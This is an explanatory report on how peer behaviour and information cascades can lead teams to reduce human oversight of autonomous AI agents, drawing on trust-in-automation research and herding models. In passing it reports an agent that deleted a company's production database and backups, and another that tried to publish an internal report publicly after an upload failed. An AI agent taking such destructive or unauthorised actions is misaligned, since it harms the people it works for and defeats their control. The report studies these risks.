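# Social proof and the erosion of human oversight over autonomous AI agents

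## What do trust, oversight and social proof mean here?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with limited human input. Agents can write and run software, send email, search databases or buy things. Users must decide how much an agent may do without asking, often with little direct knowledge of how frequently it fails. They can study its record, if one exists, and they can copy how colleagues or competitors use it. Human factors researchers have long studied how people come to trust machines, while economists and social psychologists have studied when people copy one another. Both lines of research apply to the decision of how far to trust an agent.

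For example, a team of six engineers who maintain a booking service might use a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on their computers. The agent stops for approval before each command, and answering the prompts takes about ten minutes per session. Two neighbouring teams switched the prompts off in the spring and have run about 300 sessions since. Nobody has mentioned an accident, but nobody on the booking team has seen the neighbours' logs. Should the booking team switch the prompts off too?

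The team is hypothetical, but Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers this choice. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a team can store its permission settings alongside its code to share them with every developer in the organisation, though each developer can still customise their own. The booking team may therefore receive a neighbour's settings as a file, as well as seeing what the neighbour chose.

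### How an agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's

A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm through a person who acts on it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. The attorneys could have looked up the decisions before submitting them.

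An agent can act before anyone checks what it is doing. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the production database (the live one, which customers depend on) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The same command wiped the backups and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The company later got its data back, but other losses would be permanent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, but if the report had been published, restoring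 a backup would not have made it private again.

Errors also build up over a long task. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, an agent gets through *n* steps without error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, that is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long stretches, treats this formula as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. In the evidence it reviews, long runs instead tend either to come out fine or to go badly off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that dependably moves one coloured cube but fails completely once the task needs three steps in sequence. The formula also leaves out self-correction, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers promising where mistakes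 are easy to undo. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the error and try again, but this helps much less if it has deleted the database.

So reliability, meaning how consistently an agent does a given kind of task correctly and without harm, depends on the kind of task and its length. The booking team learns rather little about how the agent would handle an overnight job on live data by watching it make short edits for a month.

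### Levels of supervision

Oversight is what people do to notice, stop or correct an agent's errors: approving actions, monitoring, steering, and auditing afterwards. Delegation is giving the agent authority to act without approval of each step. Engineers have for decades ranked the many arrangements between full approval and full delegation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named after the user's role.

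| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Acts on command | Directs the work and does the long-term planning |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work, or takes over at any point |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work | Supplies expertise and preferences |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets a failure or a high-risk step | Decides at those points, and may set the conditions beforehand |
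| Observer | Plans and carries out everything | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off switch |

The labels can be misleading. An "approver" on this scale sees only the risky steps, so the booking team, which approves every command, is nearer the top of the table. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including another that uses "consultant" for the AI, whereas this one uses it for the user.

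Real products do not fit the table exactly either. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for Claude Code. Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A bypass mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Another setting never prompts and blocks any action that would otherwise have needed a prompt, unless someone has approved the tool in advance. A team can therefore give up prompts and limit what the agent can do at the same time.

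In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and it is now the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Because this report uses "oversight" to mean review by people, auto mode reduces oversight. That does not necessarily make the agent less safe, since Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

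Reducing oversight can be justified, but delegation is premature when the evidence of reliability is still too weak for the harm a failure could cause. As a rough example, suppose an accident like the one at PocketOS would occupy all six of the booking team's engineers for 30 hours. That is 180 hours of work, as much time as the team spends on the prompts over 1,080 sessions. Switching the prompts off saves time only if they would have prevented fewer than one such accident per 1,080 sessions. The neighbours' 300 clean sessions are too few to establish that. An agent that caused such an accident once in 300 sessions on average, more than three times too often, would still have about a 37% chance of completing 300 sessions without one. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,080 with 95% confidence would take over 3,200 clean sessions.

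The calculation leaves out lost customers, and it assumes that an engineer reading the prompts would have caught the fatal command, which is far from certain. But it does show how much the result depends on how much damage a failure would do. If the agent worked on a disposable copy of the database, 300 clean sessions would be more than enough.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or actions. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence.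 An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. An engineer with a deadline may switch off an agent's approval prompts while privately doubting the agent, so other people's settings do not reveal whether they trust their agents.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's actual reliability on a given task. Lee and See credit the idea to Muir in 1987 and to Lee and Moray in 1994, and their review built it into a general account of when people rely on machines appropriately. People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

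Lee and See add two requirements that matter for agents. Trust should have good *resolution*, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It should also be *specific* to the function and the moment. An engineer who trusts an agent to handle databases because they trust it to write tests has trust with low specificity, even if their average level of trust is about right.

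For a single output, the possibilities fit in a small table.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is one way to end up in the lower left cell. It can occur even when a person gives formal approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role, and *Defining AI Agents* notes a risk of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy it discusses.

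Nobody can fill in the table from people's behaviour alone. Biswas and Lin sorted 368,644 replies to chatbot answers by whether the user accepted the answer, asked for support or disputed it. In about 71% of the replies, the user carried on without visibly checking or challenging the answer. This figure is not a rate of over-reliance, because the transcripts don't show which answers were right, and users may have checked elsewhere. Measures of attitude have the same gap. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires comparing trust with independent evidence of performance. The study had no such evidence and instead asked people to judge their own calibration, which is not the same as measuring it.

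Trust is also hard to calibrate through experience. Lee and See observe that people have to rely on a system that acts in order to watch it work, unlike one that only displays information. Once they rely on it, success may lead them to monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults because they no longer see them. A team that has never let the agent run freely has almost no evidence of its own about how that would go, so other people's choices are the obvious substitute.

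### Social proof

Social proof is treating other people's behaviour as evidence of what is correct or wise. It differs from learning about other people's results. If the neighbouring teams handed over complete logs of their 300 sessions, the booking team would have real but imperfect evidence of the agent's reliability. If the booking team knows only that its neighbours have switched off their prompts, it has social proof, and the value of that depends on what the neighbours knew when they did it. They may have tested the agent for weeks or copied a third team.

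The two kinds of information often arrive together. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode presents test results and names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies where teams already run the mode as their production default. A reader who switches to auto mode after reading it could be responding to either.

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm that can carry such influence. Descriptive norms are what people see others do (here, the neighbours' settings), and injunctive norms are what people think others approve of. If the head of engineering praises teams that "trust the tools", the booking team may feel pressed to drop the prompts even if no other team has yet done so. The team might at least learn something about the agent from the neighbours' settings, but perhaps nothing from the head's approval.

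A team's private signal is the evidence it has independently of what others do, such as a command its agent issued last month that would have wiped a folder. Herding is when many people converge on one choice by copying others, whatever their motive. It includes teams that defer to better-informed neighbours and teams that are afraid of looking slow. It also includes a special case that economists call an information cascade, in which it is rational to set aside one's private signal.

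Teams can also converge without any copying. Similar people tend to be connected, a pattern called homophily, which can look like peer influence. Neighbouring teams may hire similar engineers and run similar services, and so reach the same decision separately. A change of default can also look like copying. When Anthropic moved subscribers to auto mode in August 2026, many teams' settings presumably changed within days, and an observer counting settings could have mistaken this for peer influence.

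Some older evidence suggests that social information can change how people treat a machine. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, cited by Lee and See, a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. Participants did not watch their peers act, so the result is evidence about rumour more than about imitation.

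### Two decisions

The question of whether peers shape trust in agents more than reliability does involves two decisions, whether to start using an agent and how closely to supervise it. The booking team made the first decision some time ago and now faces the second.

People seem more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisors for new tasks, or chose none. They chose none 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and came after a set of everyday moral dilemmas, so the percentages would not carry over to software teams.

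The decisions also have opposite effects on what a team learns. When a team starts using an agent under close supervision, it sees what the agent proposes and how often the agent is wrong. Reducing supervision leaves the team with less of this evidence, so a team that reduced it too early may be slow to find out.

The clearest evidence about the decision to use an agent would come from an experiment that separately varied what people learn about their peers' use and about the agent's accuracy, then recorded who adopted it. The most informative conditions are those where the two conflict, such as a popular agent with a poor record. Testing whether one "outweighs" the other also requires a common scale, such as how many percentage points of accuracy people would give up for an agent that most of their peers use. Without such a scale, an experimenter could get either answer by setting unanimous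 peers against a trivial difference in accuracy, or the reverse. Adoption records from real workplaces can add realism if the analysis accounts for homophily and changes of default.

A large peer effect would not by itself show that people are making a mistake. If the neighbours have seen far more of the agent than the booking team has, following them may bring the team's trust closer to the agent's actual reliability. It would be worrying if people followed peers just as readily when they knew those peers had no better evidence than their own.

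For supervision, the experiment has to vary how closely peers supervise their agents, rather than just whether they use them. It should measure what people do, such as which permission settings they choose, what share of actions they review and how many planted errors they catch, because stated trust is an attitude and not a behaviour. The agent's true error rate has to be known, and the study should run long enough for people to encounter some failures. Peer influence would outweigh the agent's reliability if people checked less when their peers did, and kept checking less even as they saw the agent's errors mount. Showing that a team copied its neighbours in adopting an agent would not be enough, since that team might still keep every permission prompt switched on.

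## How can careful people all copy the same mistake?

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) independently showed how people who reason correctly can all settle on the same wrong choice. In both models, this happens because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them, not because anyone is lazy or afraid of standing out.

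### The basic cascade

Suppose the teams in a large company decide one after another whether to adopt a new coding agent. Before any trials, the agent is equally likely to be reliable enough to be worth using or not. Each team runs a short, independent trial that gives the right answer with probability *p*, which is greater than one half. An intranet page lists, in order, which teams adopted the agent and which declined, but not their trial results. Adopting a reliable agent is worth as much as declining an unreliable one. If a team's evidence for and against adopting is evenly balanced, the team follows its own trial result.

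Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A good trial multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a bad trial divides them by the same number. Starting from even odds, after *g* good and *b* bad trials:

odds that the agent is reliable = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*g* − *b*)

So only the difference between good and bad trials matters. If *p* is 0.7, each good trial multiplies the odds by 7/3.

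The accounts department decides first. Its trial goes well, which puts the probability that the agent is reliable at 70%, so it adopts the agent. Anyone who reads the intranet page can work out that the trial went well.

Billing decides next, and its choice reveals its trial result. If its trial is also good, the probability rises to about 84% and Billing adopts. If its trial is bad, the two results cancel out, and Billing goes by its own trial and declines.

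If Billing adopts, Checkout knows of two good trials before it runs its own. A bad result in its own trial would cancel one of them and leave the probability at 70%, still well above one half. Checkout therefore adopts regardless of its own result, which means it is in an information cascade.

Delivery can reason the same way. It knows that Checkout would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from Checkout's choice. That leaves Delivery, and every team after it, in the same position as Checkout. Even when the page lists a thousand adopters, it still reflects the results of only two trials.

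If Accounts and Billing had made different choices, their results would have cancelled out and Checkout would have decided as if it were the first team. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one choice leads the other by two teams. At *p* = 0.7, this takes about three and a half teams on average, and the chance of no cascade after ten teams is just over 1%.

The chance of a wrong cascade, *W*, follows from taking the teams in pairs. Both trials in a pair mislead with probability (1 − *p*)², which starts a wrong cascade. They disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and then everything begins again. So *W* = (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*W*, which gives

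*W* = (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

The table compares this with each team relying on its own trial and with 21 teams sharing their results and going with the majority. In the last column, a coin toss replaces the rule for ties, as in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's original example.

| Accuracy of one trial | Wrong if a team uses only its own trial | Wrong if 21 teams pool their trials | Wrong cascade, ties go to own trial | Wrong cascade, ties settled by coin |
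|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 17% | 31% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

Copying is rational for the later teams because, at *p* = 0.7, it nearly halves their chance of being wrong. But the company could have done much better with the evidence its teams had already collected. A team that ignores its own trial loses nothing by doing so, but it leaves later teams with less to learn from. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

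Banerjee gives the example of a choice between two restaurants, A and B, with a prior probability of 51% that A is better. A hundred people choose in turn, and 99 of them have private information that favours B. If the one person whose information favours A chooses first, the second person's information cancels it, so the second person follows the slight prior and also chooses A. Everyone else ends up there too. Banerjee's formal model has a line of options, only one of which is right, but people in it follow one another to wrong choices in much the same way.

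A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. If Accounts' trial were 71% accurate and everyone else's 70%, Billing would defer to Accounts even after a bad trial of its own, and so would every other team. The whole company would then be wrong whenever Accounts was, which is 29% of the time instead of 16%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that later teams would do better if the leader were slightly less accurate than they are, because Billing would then use its own evidence. But an expert who decides late can break a cascade.

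All this depends on people seeing each other's choices. Colleagues usually know who uses an agent, but they may not know who has stopped approving its actions unless they can check a shared settings file, as the booking team could. So the model probably fits decisions to start using an agent better than decisions to stop supervising it. The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two decisions.

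### When a mistake costs more than a success saves

Now suppose the teams already use the agent and are deciding in turn whether to switch off its approval prompts, with everyone's settings visible. If the agent is reliable enough to work unapproved, a team that delegates gains *G* in saved time. If it isn't, the team loses *L*. Keeping the prompts on gains and loses nothing. A team that puts the probability of reliability at *q* should delegate only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, that is, if

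*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss is four times the gain, the team has to be more than 80% sure.

With even prior odds and trials that are 70% accurate, Accounts can be no more than 70% sure after a good trial, so it keeps its prompts on. It would have done the same after a bad trial, so Billing learns nothing from Accounts' choice and is in the same position. Nobody ever delegates, even if every trial in the company goes well. Two teams that compared good results would be 84% sure and could both reasonably switch the prompts off, but they can't learn each other's results from the settings alone.

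The result changes if everyone starts out 70% sure, perhaps because of published test results. Accounts now delegates if its trial is good, which takes it to 84%, but not if its trial is bad, which takes it to 50%. If Accounts delegates and Billing's own trial is also good, Billing reaches about 93% and delegates too. After that, even a bad trial leaves Checkout at 84%, above the bar, so Checkout and every later team will delegate whatever their own trials show.

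Refusal locks in faster. If Accounts keeps its prompts, everyone infers that its trial was bad and the shared estimate drops to 50%. As before, a single good trial can't then raise any team's estimate above 80%. If Accounts delegates and Billing then refuses, the estimate returns to 70% and the process starts again. If *u* is the chance that a trial looks good, the chance that the company ends up delegating is *u*²/(1 − *u*(1 − *u*)). This is 62% for a reliable agent (*u* = 0.7) and 11% for an unreliable one (*u* = 0.3).

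These careful teams refuse to delegate to a reliable agent 38% of the time and delegate to an unreliable one 11% of the time. Weighted by the prior and the stakes, the later teams lose about twice as much on average through needless caution as through recklessness. Copying can therefore lead rational teams to trust agents too little as well as too much, and when failures are serious, they may well supervise too much. A company where nobody has switched off the prompts may not have had any bad trials.

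The result is sensitive to the teams' shared prior. Raising it from 50% to 70% has exactly the same effect as one good trial, yet it turns a company that would never delegate into one where two early choices can determine what later teams do. Anything that reaches every team at once, such as a vendor's claims, could have this effect whether or not it is accurate.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even though the number of people in it makes it look solid. In the basic example, the thousandth adopter is no surer than Checkout was. If the company publishes one more bad trial, as accurate as any team's own, the shared estimate falls from 84% to 70%. A team whose own trial was bad is then back at even odds and declines to adopt. If teams settle ties by coin toss, even slightly weaker evidence is enough to make that team decline, because Billing may have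 adopted on a toss rather than a good trial.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with other reasons for uniformity. If people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product works better the more people use it, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to shift, whereas new adopters in a cascade don't have this effect. So how people respond to a small piece of bad news about a popular practice gives some indication of why they were following it.

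Bikhchandani and colleagues take their historical examples from farming. Ryan and Gross reported in 1943 that the Iowa farmers they interviewed took nine years on average to plant hybrid corn after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues read this delay as a possible cascade of refusal that ended once farmers had more evidence. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a hybrid that tripled their yields rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Neither case is a clean test of copying, because farmers also learn from their own harvests, and the nine-year delay could simply reflect the price of seed.

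New public information can easily overturn a mistaken cascade, but only if it arrives. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals that are as accurate as a private one. If signals are 75% accurate and people break ties by tossing a coin, the chance that the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one, and 98% with an average of ten. An agent's failures may be too rare or too well hidden to provide even that many signals.

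### When groups do learn

Whether a group eventually gets the answer right depends largely on how strong one person's evidence can be. In the basic model, no trial can move the odds by more than a factor of 7/3. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analysed a much wider range of evidence. They found that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice if there is a limit to how strong the evidence can be. Without a limit, someone occasionally gets evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. When that person goes against the crowd, those who choose later can infer that they had a very good reason, and the group eventually learns the truth.

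Evidence about whether agents are safe is probably lopsided. A single deleted database can nearly prove that an agent is not safe to leave alone, but no team can run enough clean sessions in a short trial to prove that it is. If so, a herd that wrongly delegates should break up in time, provided that someone has such an experience before choosing and others notice the choice. A herd that wrongly refuses could last, because no short trial produces strong enough evidence of safety to change its mind.

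Smith and Sørensen also allow people to want different things, in which case the group may never converge. Beliefs can settle at a point where past choices don't clearly show anyone which option suits them, and people of each type keep splitting between the two options indefinitely. Something similar could happen with teams that use agents. If some teams work on disposable copies of a database and others on the live one, and outsiders can't tell which is which, a list of who switched off their prompts could be nearly useless as evidence of reliability.

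Finer-grained choices can help. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how sure somebody was, but when a choice shifts with every small change in confidence, later people can learn almost everything their predecessors knew (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research). Suppose each team published the exact share of the agent's actions it reviews. If a team reviews 40% after a bad trial and 25% after a good one, others can infer how its trial went, even if both figures are well below last year's. Adding just one or two more options is less dependable. According to the survey, an attractive middle option can start a cascade sooner, because people settle on it without using their own information. A permission mode between "approve everything" and "approve nothing" might have that effect, though nobody appears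 to have tested it.

The two-state model is a simplification, since an agent may be reliable at some tasks and not at others. According to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, when there are more than two possible states, whether a group learns depends on how its members' preferences and information fit together, and the strength of the evidence is no longer enough to predict it.

### When everyone asks the same AI

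The basic model also assumes that trials are independent. This assumption might fail if teams ask a chatbot whether the agent is safe to leave unattended instead of running their own trials. If ten teams ask the same chatbot, they may all be relying on a single opinion.

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this kind of dependence. A fraction λ of people see the same AI forecast, which is right with probability *q*<sub>A</sub>. Each of the others has independent evidence that is right with probability *q*<sub>I</sub>. Everyone can see the choices but not who used the AI. Wang's example is a line of analysts deciding whether to recommend a stock, and the model covers any yes-or-no question people might put to a shared adviser.

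Repeated use of one forecast makes a run of identical choices more likely, which Wang calls *echo-herding*. An opposing effect, the *echo-discount*, occurs because people who know that others use the AI will suspect that such a run is one forecast repeated. They give the run less weight and keep using their own evidence for longer.

If the AI is less accurate than independent evidence, its users start to follow the crowd before anyone else does, so their choices never reveal its forecast. Which effect is stronger then depends on how people settle ties. If they follow their own signal, echo-herding is stronger, and any amount of shared AI use makes a wrong cascade more likely than in the standard model. If they toss a coin, a small share of AI users makes wrong cascades less likely, because they delay the point at which everyone else starts to follow the crowd. Once more than half the people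 use the AI, wrong cascades become more likely under the coin toss too.

A very accurate AI produces a different outcome. Eventually someone using the AI contradicts the crowd, everyone infers the AI's forecast from that choice, and the forecast is strong enough evidence that they follow it. If independent evidence is 70% accurate, this happens once the AI is more than about 84.5% accurate. The chance of a wrong cascade then equals the AI's error rate, however many people use it. With a 90% accurate AI, the group is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 16% in the basic model. But the group is no more accurate than the AI alone, and separate companies that consulted the same AI on the same question would all be wrong whenever it was.

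Between those two cases, a more accurate AI can make the group do worse. When one person in ten uses the AI and independent evidence is 70% accurate, Wang finds two points at which a tiny gain in the AI's accuracy raises the chance of a wrong cascade, by about three percentage points at one and four at the other.

These results assume ideal reasoners who know how many others use the AI and how accurate it is. The echo-discount depends on that knowledge. A team that mistakes ten adoptions for ten separate trials will not discount them, and will get only the harmful half of Wang's trade-off.

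### Thresholds

People may also follow others for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will, and leaves the reason for it open. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. An engineer might similarly wait for others to switch off approval prompts first, if being the only one to have done so would look bad after an accident.

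Suppose ten engineers each have a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for how many others must switch off their prompts before they do the same. The engineer with threshold 0 switches them off without waiting for anyone else. The engineer with threshold 1 follows, then the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have switched off their prompts.

If the engineer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first engineer would still switch off the prompts, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so no one would follow. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of engineers working without prompts would fall from ten to one.

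In general, if *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The spread stops when *r*(*t* + 1) = *r*(*t*). Granovetter's example has a hundred people, and there too, changing one threshold from 1 to 2 leaves a single rioter. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group does. A manager comparing the two sets of engineers would probably decide that one was reckless and the other responsible.

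Real groups are probably less sensitive to small changes in the thresholds, since Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. If just one more engineer in the stalled group tries working without prompts on a whim, the two engineers with thresholds of 2 will follow, and the practice will then spread to all ten.

Unlike a cascade, this process doesn't require anyone to learn anything about the agent. If the thresholds come from fear of blame, publishing a bad trial result might not change the engineers' behaviour.

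### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the cascade model many times, usually with coloured balls. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* reports a version that Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran in 2002 and 2003. A die roll selected one of two urns. In some sessions, one urn held six blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and six red. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball from the selected urn. The students then took turns guessing which urn it was, and everyone could see each guess. A correct guess paid a dollar and a wrong one ten cents.

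In the best-known early experiment, Anderson and Holt (1997) put people in lines of six and gave each a signal that was right two times in three. They reported good support for the theory. By Goeree and colleagues' count, 64% of the sequences in that experiment contained a cascade that lasted to the end. But people whose own signal contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which the theory rules out. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people were applying Bayes' rule and found little sign of it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their results much better.

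Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40. In theory nearly every line of 40 should fall into a cascade and stay there, but only 8 of the 116 did. In the rest, cascades formed, broke and formed again, more than seven times per line on average when the signals were weak. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a signal that contradicted the crowd. Others recognised this, which made later choices more likely to move towards the truth. The next cascade was right in more than 21% of cases after a wrong one broke, but wrong in less than 6% after a right one broke. People whose evidence balanced exactly followed their own signal 85% of the time, which supports one of the model's more arbitrary assumptions.

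*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. A person who wants to be right should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against it were worse than two to one. When following others was the better choice, most participants didn't do it. According to an earlier version of the study, participants earned 53% of what was possible in those situations, barely more than they would have earned by guessing.

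Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* overstates the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the participants were told the true figures. Using those figures, and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they still find that people cling to their own signals, but less stubbornly. The average participant switched when the chance of being wrong reached 61%, against 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias at all. It seems fairly certain that people follow others too rarely, but less certain by how much.

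This stubbornness makes the individual's own decision slightly worse on average but helps everyone who decides later. In the basic model with trials that are 60% accurate, a team that gets a bad trial after two adoptions faces odds of 1.5 to 1 that its own result is misleading. In theory it should follow the others. If it instead requires odds of two to one before overriding its own trial, it acts on that trial, the company learns from its choice, and a cascade needs a lead of three instead of two. The chance of a wrong cascade then falls from 31% to 23%. The milder estimate from Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, about 1.6 to 1, is just high enough to give the same result. With trials that are 70% accurate, neither estimate changes anything, because two adoptions already put the odds at 2.3 to 1.

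The laboratory results therefore count against the strict version of the theory, in which a couple of early choices fix everyone's behaviour permanently, but not against its central point that visible choices carry less information than their number suggests. They also count against the idea that people give too much weight to what others do, at least where each person has good evidence and knows exactly how good it is. The evidence is less clear outside that setting. In field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade, cited in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, financial professionals followed others' mistakes instead of their own signals.

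The participants in the urn experiments also got their private signals without effort. An engineer has to spend an afternoon running a trial to get one, and is less likely to bother if forty teams have already adopted the agent. An engineer who skips the trial has no private signal to overweight. For this reason, models in which people must spend resources to get their own evidence tend to produce worse learning than the basic model.

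## Does peer use sway people more than evidence of accuracy?

People deciding whether to use a machine rarely know exactly how good their evidence is, unlike the participants in the urn experiments. They may have read an accuracy figure, heard how many others use the machine, or watched it make mistakes. Experiments have tested all three influences, mostly one at a time.

### The maze experiment

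*Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018) makes the most direct comparison. Participants solved mazes against the clock for money and could pay for an algorithm's help, which they knew was imperfect. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), before choosing, participants learned either the algorithm's probability of success or how often earlier participants had used it. Others chose without any information. The researchers also recorded physiological signals to gauge mental effort and engagement.

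In an experiment with a maze helper, information about others' use affected adoption more than information about accuracy, and it left people with a lower mental load. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of social norms and AI use, cites this result as evidence that observing others use AI increases adoption more than learning about its accuracy. That claim is broader than what the experiment tested, because participants read a usage rate and did not watch anyone use the helper. The result also depends on the particular success and usage rates they saw.

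Participants may also have had good reason to respond more strongly to the usage rate. People can't judge from an algorithm's success rate alone whether its help is worth the price, because that also depends on how well they would do without it. Earlier participants had weighed the help against its price, so their choices were evidence of whether it was worth buying.

People who adopted the algorithm without any information were less engaged in the task and performed worse, while those who adopted it after learning about others' use were more engaged and performed better. Peer information also improved performance more than accuracy information did. These results are evidence that social proof does not always make people stop paying attention. Alexander and colleagues suggest that performance improves when people have a reason to monitor the algorithm. A usage rate below 100% might provide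 one, since it shows that some people decided not to pay for the algorithm.

This evidence is about engagement in a maze and may not extend to catching an agent's errors. Participants also chose whether to adopt the algorithm, so those persuaded by a usage rate may have differed from those who would have adopted it anyway. They learned how many others had used it, but not how closely those people had watched it. Hearing that most colleagues have stopped checking an agent could have quite a different effect from hearing that most use one.

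### Same accuracy, different crowds

Judek (2024), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, isolated the effect of peers by giving everyone the same accuracy information. In November 2022, 254 people recruited online predicted ten prices of one stock from those of a closely related stock. Beforehand, each person chose whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's would determine their bonus, which was larger for closer predictions. Everyone learned that the algorithm had previously come within 10% of the true price six times out of ten. A randomly chosen half also learned that 36% of earlier participants had used the algorithm, and the other half learned that 71% had.

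Of the 127 people in the low-use group, 51.97% chose the algorithm, compared with 65.35% of the 127 in the high-use group (p = 0.030). The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 25 points. Peer use probably influenced the choice, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

The two usage rates came from a preliminary survey of 29 people, whom Judek split by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the less enthusiastic half, 10 people out of 14 used the algorithm, compared with 5 out of 14 in the other half. Both halves had the same algorithm, so the gap between them didn't reflect its quality. Two departments' adoption rates for the same coding agent could likewise differ because of who works there.

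Following the majority was a good idea when the majority used the algorithm. The algorithm's forecasts were off by 8.56% on average, while those of people who relied on their own judgment were off by 18.51%. Using the algorithm raised the average bonus from $0.51 to $0.83, but 41% of participants still chose their own forecasts. In this setting, more social proof would have reduced under-reliance on the algorithm.

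The experiment does not show that peer use sways people more than accuracy, because accuracy never varied. Every group also saw a usage rate, so the high figure may have attracted people, the low figure may have put them off, or both. The experiment also does not rule out that participants learned something from the usage rate. They knew how accurate the algorithm had been but not how accurate they would be themselves, so they might reasonably have taken heavy use as a sign that most people forecast badly.

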